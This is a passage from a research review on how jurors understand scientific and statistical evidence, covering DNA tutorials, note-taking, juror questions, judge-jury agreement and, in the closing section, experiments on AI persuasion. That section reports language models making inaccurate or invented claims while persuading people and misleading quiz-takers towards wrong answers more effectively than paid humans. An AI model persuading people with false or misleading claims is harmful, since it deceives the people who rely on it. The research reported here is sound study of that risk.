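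The mock jurors were 470 Australians who were eligible for jury service and had answered 19 questions about DNA one to four weeks earlier. They watched a 35-minute online murder trial based on a real case. The defendant admitted driving his wife to the victim's flat but said he had waited in the car. For six of the seven groups, an expert gave the tutorial and testified that DNA from the victim's hands matched the defendant's, with a random match probability of 1 in 1 billion. The defence suggested that his wife could have carried his DNA into the flat. The seventh group heard only that the DNA tests were inconclusive.

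| | No match, no tutorial (71 people) | Match and tutorial (399 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 19 questions before the trial | 22% | 24% |
| Correct on the same questions afterwards | 38% | 61% |
| Correct on 10 new questions | 48% | 66% |
| Voted guilty | 23% | 59% |

Scores rose by 37 percentage points in the groups that received the tutorial. They rose by 16 points without it, perhaps because people had seen the questions before or guessed more often, so the tutorial accounts for about 21 points of the larger rise. People who received the tutorial also scored 18 points higher on new questions than those who did not, which suggests that they had learned more than the answers to the repeated questions.

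Every group that heard about the match also received the tutorial, so the experiment cannot show that this tutorial works better than ordinary expert testimony. For the same reason, the increase in guilty votes shows only that a DNA match is powerful evidence. To isolate the tutorial's effect on verdicts, the researchers would have needed a group that heard about the match from an expert who did not give the tutorial.

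Jurors also learned least about the random match probability (RMP). *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials*, a shorter account of the experiment, reports that the gain was almost three times as large for questions about DNA as for questions about the RMP. The tutorial spent less time on the RMP, and only three of the repeated questions covered it, so more teaching might help. But a juror who has learned how a laboratory produces a DNA profile can still commit the prosecutor's fallacy.

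### Adding pictures

Some groups only heard the tutorial, while others also saw images and animations. On the 16 repeated questions about DNA, those who saw the visuals gained 6.8 correct answers on average, compared with 6.3 for those who only listened. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096).

Summers and Wyler (2022) found something similar with mitochondrial DNA in *Impact of in-depth information and multimedia presentation on mock jurors' comprehension*. They gave 162 mock jurors written testimony from a robbery case, followed by 18 true-or-false questions. Jurors who read a detailed explanation understood the evidence and its reliability better than those who read a brief one, but adding illustrations did not reliably improve their understanding further.

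Pictures may still have affected verdicts in the Australian experiment. Overall, 56% of those who saw visuals voted guilty, compared with 65% of those who only listened, a difference that could also be due to chance (p = 0.08). Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson emphasise the results for people who scored low on DNA knowledge after the trial:

| Voted guilty | Spoken tutorial | Visuals for the DNA part only | Visuals throughout |
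|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 75% | 66% | 55% |
| High scorers | 47% | 56% | 62% |

The researchers conclude that the visuals made the verdicts of less knowledgeable jurors more like those of better-informed jurors. They may be right, but part of the gap closed because high scorers convicted more often, and that increase may be due to chance. The researchers also sorted people by their scores after the tutorial. If the visuals helped some people learn, they changed who counted as a low scorer, so the low scorers in different groups may not be comparable.

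Fewer convictions would not prove that jurors had reasoned better. With such a small random match probability (RMP), the verdict depends largely on how the defendant's DNA reached the victim's hands and whether the laboratory made a mistake, and the case has no correct answer to either question.

Visual aids can also mislead jurors. *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials* cites a 1997 experiment in which mock jurors followed computer animations even when the spoken evidence did not support them.

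### Science comics

Forensic scientists and performance artists in Scotland tried using comics to explain DNA evidence. In 2020 and 2021 they staged an online murder trial for the public, and 106 participants allowed the researchers to analyse their discussions and votes. Participants watched an actor give deliberately fast, technical DNA testimony and discussed it. They then received a comic that explained DNA evidence, including how one person can carry another's DNA to a place the other has never been.

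Before reading the comic, several participants did not know whether this was possible. Afterwards they suggested ways an acquaintance could have carried the defendant's DNA to the victim's house. Most liked the comics, though some found them patronising or too light-hearted for a murder trial, and one could not read text in all capitals.

The discussions show that people learned a useful fact, but the researchers did not test comprehension with scored questions or compare the comics with a plain written explanation. A page of text might have worked just as well, especially after testimony that was deliberately hard to follow. Participants' praise is also weak evidence of learning, since people in the Australian experiment who found the tutorial easier to follow learned slightly less from it.

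### Whether tutorials improve decisions

Hans recommends tutorials as one of several reforms to jury trials. The Australian scores support using them to teach background facts, since an advantage of about 20 points is comparable to the gain from rewriting the burglary instructions. There is much less evidence that tutorials improve verdicts. Researchers could test this by giving a tutorial to half of the mock jurors and varying both the strength of the match and the other evidence against the defendant. If the tutorial improves verdicts, jurors who receive it should convict more often than the others in strong cases and less often in weak ones.

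## Experiments on note-taking and questions to witnesses

Besides giving jurors clearer instructions and tutorials, courts can let them take notes during the evidence and send written questions to witnesses. Researchers have tested both procedures in randomised experiments with real trials, which they have rarely managed to do with other aids.

### How the procedures work

Jurors who are allowed to take notes usually get blank paper and a pen, but no advice about what to write. *The Impact of Note Taking Style and Note Availability at Retrieval* (Thorley, Baxter and Lorek, 2016) reports that courts in England and Wales let jurors take notes, while in Australia and New Zealand judges decide whether to allow it. Some judges take the notes away before deliberation.

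The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, a review of the research, lists the main objections to juror note-taking. Jurors who are writing may miss how a witness behaves. Notes may contain mistakes that other jurors trust because they are in writing, and the best note-takers may dominate the discussion. Jurors may also tire of writing, which would leave a fuller record of the side that went first. One juror in New South Wales told researchers about another who filled 17 exercise books and wanted the jury to work through every one.

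Questions need more supervision than note-taking. Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2006) describe Arizona's procedure in *Juror Questions During Trial*. Jurors write down their questions without signing them, and the judge checks for questions before each witness leaves the stand. The judge discusses each question with the lawyers, out of the jury's hearing, and applies the same rules of evidence as to a lawyer's question. The judge may refuse the question, read it out as written, or reword it. For example, if a juror asks whether the plaintiff's stamina has returned to normal, the judge may limit the question to what the witness has observed. The lawyers can then ask follow-up questions. Judges warn jurors at the start that the law rules out some questions and that they should not guess at the answers to those.

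Opponents fear that jurors' questions will slow trials down, upset the lawyers' tactics and turn jurors into advocates who take sides too early. Jurors may also resent having a question refused. In criminal trials, a juror's question might fill a gap in the prosecution's case. Dann and Hans (2004), in *Recent Evaluative Research on Jury Trial Innovations*, describe a Colorado study in which 90% of prosecutors favoured juror questions, compared with 30% of defence lawyers.

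### Two experiments in real courtrooms

Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod randomly assigned each trial to one of four procedures: notes and questions, notes only, questions only, or neither. The first experiment, which Heuer and Penrod (1988), in *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials*, report, covered 34 civil and 33 criminal trials in Wisconsin. The second covered 160 trials in 33 states. Judges, lawyers and jurors filled in questionnaires afterwards. Heuer and Penrod (1996), in *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking*, summarise both:

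| Hope or fear | Result |
|---|---|
| Notes improve memory | No evidence of this |
| Notes distract jurors | No evidence of this |
| Note-takers gain too much influence | No evidence of this |
| Notes are inaccurate or favour one side | No evidence of this |
| Questions help jurors understand the case and ease their doubts | Supported |
| Questions help get at the truth | No evidence of this |
| Questions prejudice one side | No evidence of this |

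The results on satisfaction are less clear. Jurors in Wisconsin were more satisfied with the trial if they could take notes, but according to the 1996 summary, neither notes nor questions made jurors more satisfied. Lawyers in Wisconsin said that jurors' questions gave them useful feedback, but the questions did not alert lawyers to issues that needed more attention, according to the summary.

Jurors asked fewer questions than opponents had feared. In Wisconsin, they submitted 88 questions in 33 trials. Lawyers objected to 15 of these, and the judges upheld every objection. In the second experiment, jurors asked no questions in 20 of the 71 trials that allowed them. They averaged two or more questions an hour in only three trials, although one jury submitted 65 questions.

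Jurors who ask few questions may not have understood everything. In a later pilot project in federal courts, three judges mentioned questions only at the start of their trials, and none of their seven juries asked any. Only 38% of those jurors remembered afterwards that they could ask questions. In 20 other trials, judges mentioned questions again after a witness had testified, and every jury asked at least one. In an English survey, two-thirds of jurors wanted to ask a question at some point, but only half of those felt able to.

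The experiments offer more reassurance about large harms than about small ones. If prosecutors and plaintiffs normally won half their trials and allowing questions changed that rate by ten percentage points, a simple comparison using 160 trials would miss the change about three times in four.

The evidence on benefits has a different weakness, in that most of it consists of participants' impressions. Jurors who could ask questions felt better informed, but the researchers did not check whether they were. In the second experiment, the researchers asked jurors how well they remembered the evidence but did not test their memory.

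In Wisconsin, Heuer and Penrod gave 550 jurors a multiple-choice test of memory and understanding, and those who had taken notes did no better. However, the jurors could take the test home, and they completed it without their notes, on average about two days after the trial. A third of the jurors who were allowed to take notes chose not to, so the note-takers may have differed from the others in more than their note-taking.

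### Testing memory in the laboratory

Taking notes usually improves memory in mock trials. In a 1994 experiment by David Rosenhan and colleagues, 144 students watched 75 minutes of opening speeches from a fraud case, and half could take notes. The note-takers, who kept their notes during the test, remembered more. Among them, those with fuller and better organised notes remembered most.

In *Effects of Notetaking on Verdicts and Evidence Processing in a Civil Trial*, ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois (1994) played a two-hour recording of a chemical injury case to 192 adults. The four plaintiffs had injuries of differing severity, and note-takers were better at matching the awards to the injuries. They also recalled more of the relevant evidence.

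A full transcript does not seem to have the same effect. The Scottish Government's review describes a 2001 experiment by Horowitz and ForsterLee in which 195 adults watched a one-hour trial, again with four plaintiffs. Transcripts and notes improved recall about equally, but only the juries that took notes became better at deciding who deserved compensation and how much. A transcript is hard to search and leaves jurors to work out which facts belong to which plaintiff, whereas jurors who take notes have to do some of that sorting as the witnesses speak.

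Notes may help most when jurors also have a reliable summary. *The cognitive effects of jury aids on decision-making in complex civil litigation* (Forsterlee, Kent and Horowitz, 2005) reports an experiment with 279 people in which some juries received written summaries of the expert testimony. Juries with both notes and summaries awarded more to the most severely injured plaintiffs than juries with one aid or neither, but did not award more to the other plaintiffs.

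### Writing notes and rereading them

Taking notes could help jurors in two ways. Deciding what to write makes them pay attention and connect new facts with earlier ones, which may fix the facts in memory even if they never reread their notes. They can also look up facts they would otherwise forget. Researchers can separate these effects by taking some people's notes away before the test.

In 1994, ForsterLee and colleagues compared note-takers who had their notes with note-takers who did not. The two groups performed almost identically, so the researchers attributed the benefit to the act of writing. The Scottish Government interprets the same experiment differently, because on the memory test only the people who kept their notes did significantly better than those who had taken none. Both descriptions can be true if the two note-taking groups had similar scores but only one scored significantly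 better than the group that took no notes.

Thorley, Baxter and Lorek repeated the comparison with 130 mock jurors, nearly all students, who watched a 30-minute film of a murder trial. Some had blank paper, while others had a structured notebook with a section for each witness and separate spaces for the prosecution's and defence's questions. Everyone then wrote down what they could remember of the trial's 210 details and judged whether 24 statements about it were true.

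| Type of notes | Details written in the notes | Details recalled | True statements recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7% | 78% |
| Blank paper, taken away | 14% | 11% | 79% |
| Blank paper, kept | 16% | 12% | 78% |
| Structured notebook, taken away | 26% | 12% | 80% |
| Structured notebook, kept | 26% | 18% | 79% |

Taking notes raised recall from about 15 details to about 24, even when people could not keep the notes. Letting them keep ordinary notes added almost nothing, but letting them keep a structured notebook raised recall to about 38 details. Rereading seems to help only if people can find what they need. *Assisting Jurors* (Hope, Eales and Mirashi, 2014), an earlier experiment with 58 people, also found that structured notebooks improved recall more than blank paper did.

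Time to reread notes may matter as much as their layout. In *Note Taking and Note Reviewing Enhance Jurors' Recall of Trial Information*, a 2016 study by Thorley, some note-takers reviewed their notes before a recall test, while others went over the trial in their heads or did an unrelated task. According to the Scottish Government, ten minutes of reviewing improved recall further. Judges might therefore help jurors with ordinary notes by giving them a few minutes to read before deliberating.

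These results also suggest why Heuer and Penrod found no effect on memory. In the 2016 experiment with structured notebooks, notes made no difference when people only had to recognise true statements, and a multiple-choice test also relies on recognition. Asking jurors how well they remember is no better, because every group in the 2016 experiment thought it could remember about 70% of the trial, although one recalled more than twice as much as another. Heuer and Penrod could therefore have missed a real improvement in both of their experiments. But the laboratory trials lasted at most a few hours, and nobody has shown that notes improve memory of a trial lasting several days.

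Practice makes jurors write more, but it is unclear whether it helps them remember more. Lorek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors' Note Taking*, showed 60 students two filmed trials a week apart and took their notes away each time. On average, the students wrote down 41 correct details at the first trial and 48 at the second, but the number they recalled rose only from 35 to 37, which could be due to chance. Students with longer notes recalled more at both trials. Based on that relationship, writing down seven more details should increase recall by only about two to four, and the experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size reliably.

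Lorek and colleagues also found that, in the criminal trial, the odds of a guilty vote were about five times higher for each additional piece of important incriminating evidence that a student recalled. This does not show that memory caused the verdict, because the students voted before they wrote down what they remembered, and some may have remembered the evidence that supported their vote. In the experiment with structured notebooks, the groups that recalled more were no more or less likely to convict.

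### What jurors ask experts

Jurors' questions can show what they are trying to understand during a trial. Diamond and colleagues collected all 829 questions that jurors submitted in 50 civil trials in Arizona, along with recordings of the deliberations. More than half of the trials were about motor vehicle accidents. The judges allowed answers to 76% of the questions. Handling the questions took about 34 minutes per trial, or a minute and a half for each hour in court.

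Few jurors behaved like advocates. The researchers classed 69 questions (8%) as argumentative because the juror seemed to be making a point rather than seeking information. Thirty of the trials had no such questions. The trial with the most had ten, and a single juror probably wrote eight of them. When a question was refused, jurors generally accepted it calmly. During deliberations, jurors explicitly mentioned only 11% of the questions they had submitted, so the answers did not displace discussion of the other evidence.

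In the largest group of questions (42%), jurors tried to check a witness's account against something else, such as a test result, a safety rule or how such accidents usually happen. Jurors in one case asked whether any scan had shown an injury that an expert said she could feel.

Jurors asked the 122 experts who testified in person 257 questions. Only 15 (5.8%) were about the experts' credentials or experience, while many were about other possible causes of the plaintiff's injury or how the expert had reached a conclusion. Jurors also often asked witnesses of all kinds about causation, which accounted for 32% of all questions in trials where the defendant admitted carelessness but denied that it had injured the plaintiff.

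Diamond and colleagues take jurors' questions to experts as evidence that jurors engage with the content of the testimony instead of deferring to prestige. This is encouraging, given that jurors in the earlier mock trial relied on credentials when the science was very complex. But experts usually describe their qualifications first, so jurors have little reason to ask about them. A juror can also ask a good question about the method, fail to follow the answer, and then trust the expert with the more impressive career.

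In one malpractice case, the plaintiff claimed that a series of treatments had damaged his nerves and left him partly paralysed. A juror asked how soon paralysis would appear after such damage, and the defence's expert said it would be immediate. The jurors discussed the timing three times and found for the defendant. The question was useful because the timing could help show whether the treatments were to blame, but the answer came from an expert working for one side.

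### Memory and statistical reasoning

Jurors can write down a match statistic correctly and still misunderstand it. For example, a juror might correctly note a random-match probability of 1 in 1 billion and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, but then multiply the two figures instead of adding them. The juror would then treat the match as a billion times stronger than it is.

Notes can also preserve a mistake. A juror who hears that 1 in 100,000 people would match and writes "1 in 100,000 that he's innocent" has recorded the prosecutor's fallacy. Rereading the note will not reveal the error and may make the juror more confident in it.

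This may be why notes improved awards in the trials with several plaintiffs but did not measurably improve comprehension of the DNA evidence in the Delaware mock trial. Jurors need an accurate record to keep four people's injuries apart, and with that record they can see who was hurt most. To use a match statistic, jurors must also combine it correctly with the other evidence. Dann and Hans report that 89% of the Delaware jurors who could take notes thought the notes had helped them remember or understand the evidence, and the notes may have helped them remember it.

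Letting jurors question the expert could correct a fallacy directly. A juror might ask whether "1 in 100,000" is the chance that the defendant is innocent, and the expert could explain why it is not. But jurors have no reason to ask about a statistic they feel sure they understand, and Thompson and Newman's participants often felt sure while accepting false interpretations.

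## What the verdicts and deliberations of real juries show

Researchers who write a mock case can work out the right answer in advance, but they need some other standard for real trials. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago asked judges across the United States to record the verdict they would have given without a jury, then compared it with the jury's verdict.

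Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated the comparison with felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. In both sets of figures, half of the hung juries (those that could not agree) count as convictions and half as acquittals:

| | 1950s (3,576 trials) | 2000–2001 (318 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
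| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the earlier trials and 75% of the later ones. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient.

Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because judges and juries both convict most defendants. In the 1950s trials, judges would have convicted 83% of the time and juries did so 67% of the time. If juries had convicted at that rate at random, they would still have agreed with the judge in 61% of trials. Civil trials are a better test, since plaintiffs win about half of them and random verdicts would match the judge's only about half the time. Vidmar reports that Kalven and Zeisel also found 78% agreement on liability in more than 4,000 civil trials, with juries favoring the plaintiff in about half of the disagreements. In Heuer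 and Penrod's 67 civil trials, some of which judges had picked for their complexity, agreement was only 63%. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 75%.

### Why juries acquit more often

Kalven and Zeisel thought that juries demand more proof than judges do, and later data support them. Judges rated the strength of the evidence for conviction from 1 to 7. In trials they rated 4, judges would have convicted 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. In trials rated 5, the figures were over 90% for judges and nearly 80% for juries. Juries still convicted more often when the evidence was stronger.

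Kalven and Zeisel also suggested that close evidence "liberates" jurors to act on values outside the law. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) re-examines this idea. Under both explanations, judges and juries should disagree most in close cases, which is what Eisenberg and colleagues found. In Washington, judge and jury agreed in only 4 of 12 weapons trials. That looks more like jurors disliking a law than a general demand for proof, but 12 trials are too few to be sure.

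Some of the gap may also come from the method. A judge's answer on a research form doesn't affect the defendant, and the judge might be more cautious about writing "guilty" if it did.

### Why agreement does not prove understanding

Kalven and Zeisel concluded that juries in criminal trials understand the evidence. *Jury Research in America* describes this as an inference, based partly on the high rate of agreement between judges and juries and on the fact that, when they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. This pattern would count against confusion if confused jurors made mistakes in both directions. But the prosecution has to prove its case, so jurors who cannot follow the evidence have a good reason to acquit, and confusion could also make juries more lenient than judges.

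The later study, like Heuer and Penrod's, found little link between complexity and disagreement. However, judges rated the evidence highly complex in only 13 of 289 trials, so the result is weak evidence about difficult science.

Judges and jurors may also agree because they share habits of reasoning, sound or not. Vidmar notes that when Wells gave his problems about purely statistical evidence to 111 experienced trial judges and 740 students, neither group gave the statistics much weight in its verdicts.

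If every trial has one correct verdict, either the judge or the jury was wrong in each of the 22% of trials where they disagreed, so their error rates add up to at least 22%. The figures cannot show how many of those errors were the judge's and how many the jury's, or how often both were wrong in the same trial.

### Checking verdicts against doctors' opinions

Medical malpractice trials offer a standard that does not depend on the judge. Before deciding whether to settle, insurers and hospitals often ask doctors to rate the care privately, and the jury never sees the ratings. Vidmar describes a study by Henry Farber and Michelle White of 465 claims against one hospital, 26 of which went to a jury:

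| Doctors' rating of the care | Hospital won | Plaintiff won |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 13 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 9 | 2 |
| Bad | 0 | 2 |

No verdict contradicted a clear rating, but only two trials involved care the doctors rated as bad, perhaps because the hospital settled most such claims. A study of 988 malpractice trials in New Jersey also found that verdicts tended to follow doctors' ratings.

A smaller Florida study, in which the doctors worked for the researchers, found a looser match. Plaintiffs won 24 of 37 trials. The doctors had rated the defendant negligent in about two-thirds of the trials that plaintiffs won and about a third of those they lost, so about a third of all the verdicts went against the doctors' opinion. Juries did much better than chance, but a third is not a small share, even if the doctors made some mistakes.

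### Thirteen complex trials

Lempert (1993), in *Civil Juries and Complex Cases*, examined 13 long or technical trials that scholars or journalists had already investigated, and rated how defensible each verdict was. Hans reports that Lempert rated 11 verdicts as highly or moderately defensible and two as low. The trials were not a random sample, and journalists may be more likely to investigate a trial that seems to have gone wrong. Even if the sample had been random, the true share of poor verdicts in complex trials could be anywhere from 2% to 45%.

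In two of the trials, according to Vidmar, who counts 12 in the review, only a specialist could have understood the expert evidence adequately.

Lempert traced the weaker verdicts largely to lawyers and judges. In an asbestos trial, the plaintiffs' expert testified that asbestosis, a lung disease, gets worse over time. The jurors assumed that every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected, and set each one's damages accordingly. The disease does not progress the same way in everyone, but the defence called no witness to explain this. Jurors can therefore treat plaintiffs alike because nobody has given them a reason to distinguish between them, and not only because they have too much to remember.

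The jurors made mistakes too. Selvin and Picus (1987), in *Debate Over Jury Performance*, interviewed them about the trial, in which four insulation workers or their widows had sued ten manufacturers. The jury awarded $3.9 million in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. The jury included expenses it was not supposed to consider and added a sum for legal fees.

### The Woburn verdict form

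The other case shows how a verdict form can go wrong. Families in Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed polluted drinking water for eight cases of leukaemia and sued two companies, W.R. Grace and Beatrice. The judge divided the trial into phases, and the jury first had to decide whether the companies had polluted two of the town's wells. Pacelle (1986) interviewed five of the six jurors for *Contaminated Verdict*.

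The judge gave the jurors four questions about each company instead of asking for a simple verdict. They found Grace responsible but not Beatrice. The second question was when chemicals from Grace's site had first contributed substantially to the pollution, and they answered "not determined". The fourth was meant to be the same question about chemicals that Grace had dumped negligently. Its wording was so tangled that the jurors thought it meant when Grace had dumped enough to pollute the wells eventually, and they answered September 1973. The two answers contradicted each other, so the judge ordered a new trial. Grace then settled for about $8 million.

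Pacelle blames the questions, but Keating, the lawyer who defended Grace, calls the jurors "virtually clueless" and their verdict a compromise. Some evidence supports his view. The experts disagreed about whether the chemicals would take three years or 25 years to reach the wells, and the jurors could not decide whom to believe. They spent eight days on the first question. Then, with the foreman due to leave for heart surgery, they answered nearly all the questions in a day.

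Still, "not determined" is a reasonable answer when neither side's expert is convincing. According to Pacelle, the jurors would have given the same answer to the fourth question if they had understood it. Clearer wording would therefore have made their answers consistent, though the plaintiffs might then have lost the case. It would not have helped the jurors choose between the experts.

### Inside the jury room

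Interviews depend on what jurors remember and are willing to admit. The recorded deliberations of the 50 civil juries in Arizona avoid this problem. Hans quotes Shari Diamond, who led the project, as saying that jurors with "greater mastery of the evidence" helped the others and tended to be the most influential.

The juries also handled the law better than many experiments would suggest. Diamond, Murphy and Rose report in *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations* that the jurors paid substantial attention to the judge's instructions and, after some struggle, understood most of the law reasonably well. In the Dallas experiment, people who heard an old instruction once could explain only 13% of its legal points. The two results are compatible because the Arizona jurors had a case to apply the law to and other people to discuss it with. Recordings can also miss errors, because a juror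 may misunderstand an instruction and say nothing.

A well-informed juror does not always share what he knows. In the Woburn trial, a painting contractor named Robert Fox did most of the talking. He was the only juror who realised that "not determined" would badly damage the plaintiffs' case. He did not explain this to everyone, and he reassured an ally that it was "not a very severe guilty verdict". He also suggested the September 1973 date, which the others accepted without much thought.

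Older research suggests another limit on how far one juror can lead the rest. *Jury Research in America* reports that the side with a majority on the first ballot eventually wins in about 90% of cases. A knowledgeable juror may still sway others before the first vote, or improve their reasons without changing the result.

### What jurors find hardest

In surveys, jurors say that scientific, technical and economic evidence is one of the hardest parts of their task, especially when it involves statistical calculations and probabilities. Arthur Austin conducted more detailed interviews with two juries that had heard the same antitrust case, and concluded that they understood the basic facts but little of the economics.

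Jurors' reports of confusion may exaggerate or understate the problem. Vidmar cites Lempert's warning that jurors who were confused may assume that everyone was, and that jurors forget details in the weeks before an interview. But jurors cannot report confusion they did not notice.

### Whether mock trials predict real verdicts

The main errors in mock trials do not seem to depend on the use of students as participants, which critics often complain about. Goodman's students and Nance and Morris's jury-pool members both gave match statistics too little weight. But education and numeracy affect how well people understand some evidence, so error rates among students are a poor guide to error rates among jurors.

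People also make these errors when they watch a filmed trial. Smith and colleagues found that people who watched one gave the statistics only slightly too little weight on average. Thompson and Schumann found a large shortfall when they showed people a four-hour film of a murder trial, in an experiment separate from their written cases. These experiments used different cases, so they cannot isolate the effect of film.

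Many mock trials leave out cross-examination. Hans cites an experiment by Kovera and colleagues in which cross-examination did not make students better at judging the quality of an expert's research. A real lawyer with months to prepare may do more. In the Woburn trial, Beatrice's lawyer showed that a leading expert on groundwater had not studied data on how the wells drew water from a nearby river. He also got another expert to admit lying about the year of his degree. That admission may have influenced the jury just as much, though it revealed much less about the science.

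Leaving deliberation out of a mock jury study matters more for awards than for verdicts. If the first majority usually wins, jurors' individual votes predict the verdict fairly well when most of them agree. Individual awards predict the jury's award less well, since awards in Diamond and Casper's mock price-fixing trial rose by 26% after discussion.

The lack of consequences is harder to study, because nobody can randomly assign defendants to real and imaginary prison sentences. One comparison does show that people's answers on paper can be misleading. Eisenberg and colleagues describe a 1971 study in which Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked 106 judges and 25 jurors how probable a claim must be to meet each standard of proof:

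| | Beyond reasonable doubt | Preponderance of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 89% | 61% |
| Jurors | 79% | 77% |

If people acted on these figures, juries would convict more readily than judges and find for civil plaintiffs less readily. But in real trials, juries convict less readily than judges, and when the two disagree in civil cases, each favors the plaintiff about half the time. Jurors may not know their own thresholds, or they may change them when a real person's future depends on the verdict. Discussion may also raise the threshold, as it seemed to in the Delaware mock trial.

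Mock trials are therefore better at showing which errors people make, and which wordings encourage those errors, than at predicting conviction rates or awards. Dann and Hans recommend looking for findings that different methods support. One such finding is that people have difficulty with statistics, which appears both in experiments with students and jury-pool members and in what real jurors say about their trials.

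### Frequent errors and few indefensible verdicts

Jurors often misread statistics, yet researchers find few indefensible verdicts. Deliberation probably explains only a small part of this. The Arizona recordings give some support to the idea that real juries correct the errors, but in the Delaware mock trial the defence attorney's fallacy was as common after discussion as before, and discussion may have spread the prosecutor's fallacy. In Woburn, all six jurors accepted the same misreading of a question.

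Few verdicts depend on difficult science. Vidmar cites a survey of courts in large American counties in 1992, in which car accidents and injuries on someone's property made up about two-thirds of personal injury and similar jury trials. Malpractice made up 11%, faulty products 3% and toxic substances 2%. Even a technical trial may depend on a simpler question. In one malpractice case, jurors heard more than a week of conflicting testimony about nerves and bladder tests, but the main issue was whether the surgeon had warned the patient of the risks. Mock jury researchers, by contrast, design cases in which the statistic matters.

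Lawyers may also make the evidence in real trials easier to follow. In a survey, lawyers from long federal trials said they cut and simplified their evidence for juries but not for judges. This can help jurors, but a lawyer may also leave out something they need, as the asbestos trial showed.

Verdicts are also fairly easy to defend. When the evidence is close, a reasonable person could decide either way, so even a jury that misunderstood an expert will probably reach a defensible verdict. Experimenters usually ask mock jurors for a probability, so they can detect errors that would never change a verdict. Errors are also easier to see in damage awards, because awards are numbers too, and the asbestos jury's mistakes appeared there.

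If jurors' errors stay hidden mainly because few verdicts depend on the science, they should be visible in a case where the verdict does. Joseph Sanders interviewed jurors who had found for the plaintiffs in a trial over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, despite published studies that had found no link between the drug and birth defects. Vidmar says the verdict was "very arguably" inconsistent with the science. The jurors had worked hard, but they differed widely in how well they could summarise the evidence, and they relied on misleading animal studies. Sanders attributed much of their difficulty to the defence lawyers' presentation, the judge's instructions and the rules on using research articles in court.

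## Experiments on AI persuasion and what they imply for juries

Human lawyers and experts presented the evidence in the trials and experiments so far. An AI advocate is a system that prepares or makes one side's case. It might draft an expert's report, choose how to word a statistic, or write a closing speech for a lawyer to deliver.

AI systems already do some of this work. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) reports that the manufacturer 3M paid an engineer $90,000 for a 30-page report in a lawsuit over an explosion. He had to hand over 350 pages of conversations with ChatGPT, which showed that the chatbot had written almost the whole report. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) describes using AI to imitate US Supreme Court justices' questions so that lawyers can rehearse their answers.

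No published mock-jury experiment seems to compare AI-written testimony or arguments with human-written ones. The closest is a student project, *Hypothetical Courtroom*, in which mock jurors became less confident in an expert after learning that the expert had used AI. They were reacting to the disclosure, so the result does not show how persuasive AI-written testimony would be. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided the blame for an injury among several parties, including an AI system, but AI did not argue the case. Any forecast about AI advocates therefore extrapolates from experiments in other settings, mainly those involving political opinions, quizzes and detective stories.

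### Facts that persuade and facts that are true

The largest experiments are about politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. A control group had no persuasive chat.

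The researchers tried eight sets of instructions. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

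Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

| | Average version | Most persuasive version |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. But the inaccuracies do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. If a lawyer checked an AI advocate's claims and removed the false ones, the advocate might therefore still be almost as persuasive.

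David Rand, one of the researchers, told Temple Law that they had not tested this in a courtroom but that he saw "every reason to expect" the same result there, provided people pay attention. Jurors, however, cannot converse with an advocate. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them 2.9 points more, so about a third of the conversation's effect came from the exchange itself or from the extra material in it.

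In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans. Chats with the four models in their first experiment raised support for an immigration policy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert. The comparison favours the chatbots because they typically wrote about 600 words, while the advert lasted a minute at most.

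Chen and colleagues also used the same instruction to rely on facts, and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly, but GPT-5 moved opinions by 11 points with it and 20 without it. An AI advocate trying to win may therefore not always overwhelm jurors with facts.

### Language models against paid persuaders

Political issues rarely have a correct answer, so these experiments cannot show whether persuasion leads people towards the truth. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz instead. Each of 888 people answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for being right. Some worked alone. Others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned extra for succeeding. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and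 for the wrong answer on the others.

| | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Paid human | 78% | 62% |

People working alone answered 70% of the questions correctly. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders when arguing for either right or wrong answers, and its advantage was larger when it was misleading people. But the human persuaders averaged 14 words per question, against Claude's 70, so they are a poor stand-in for a trial lawyer who has spent months on a case. In a second experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers.

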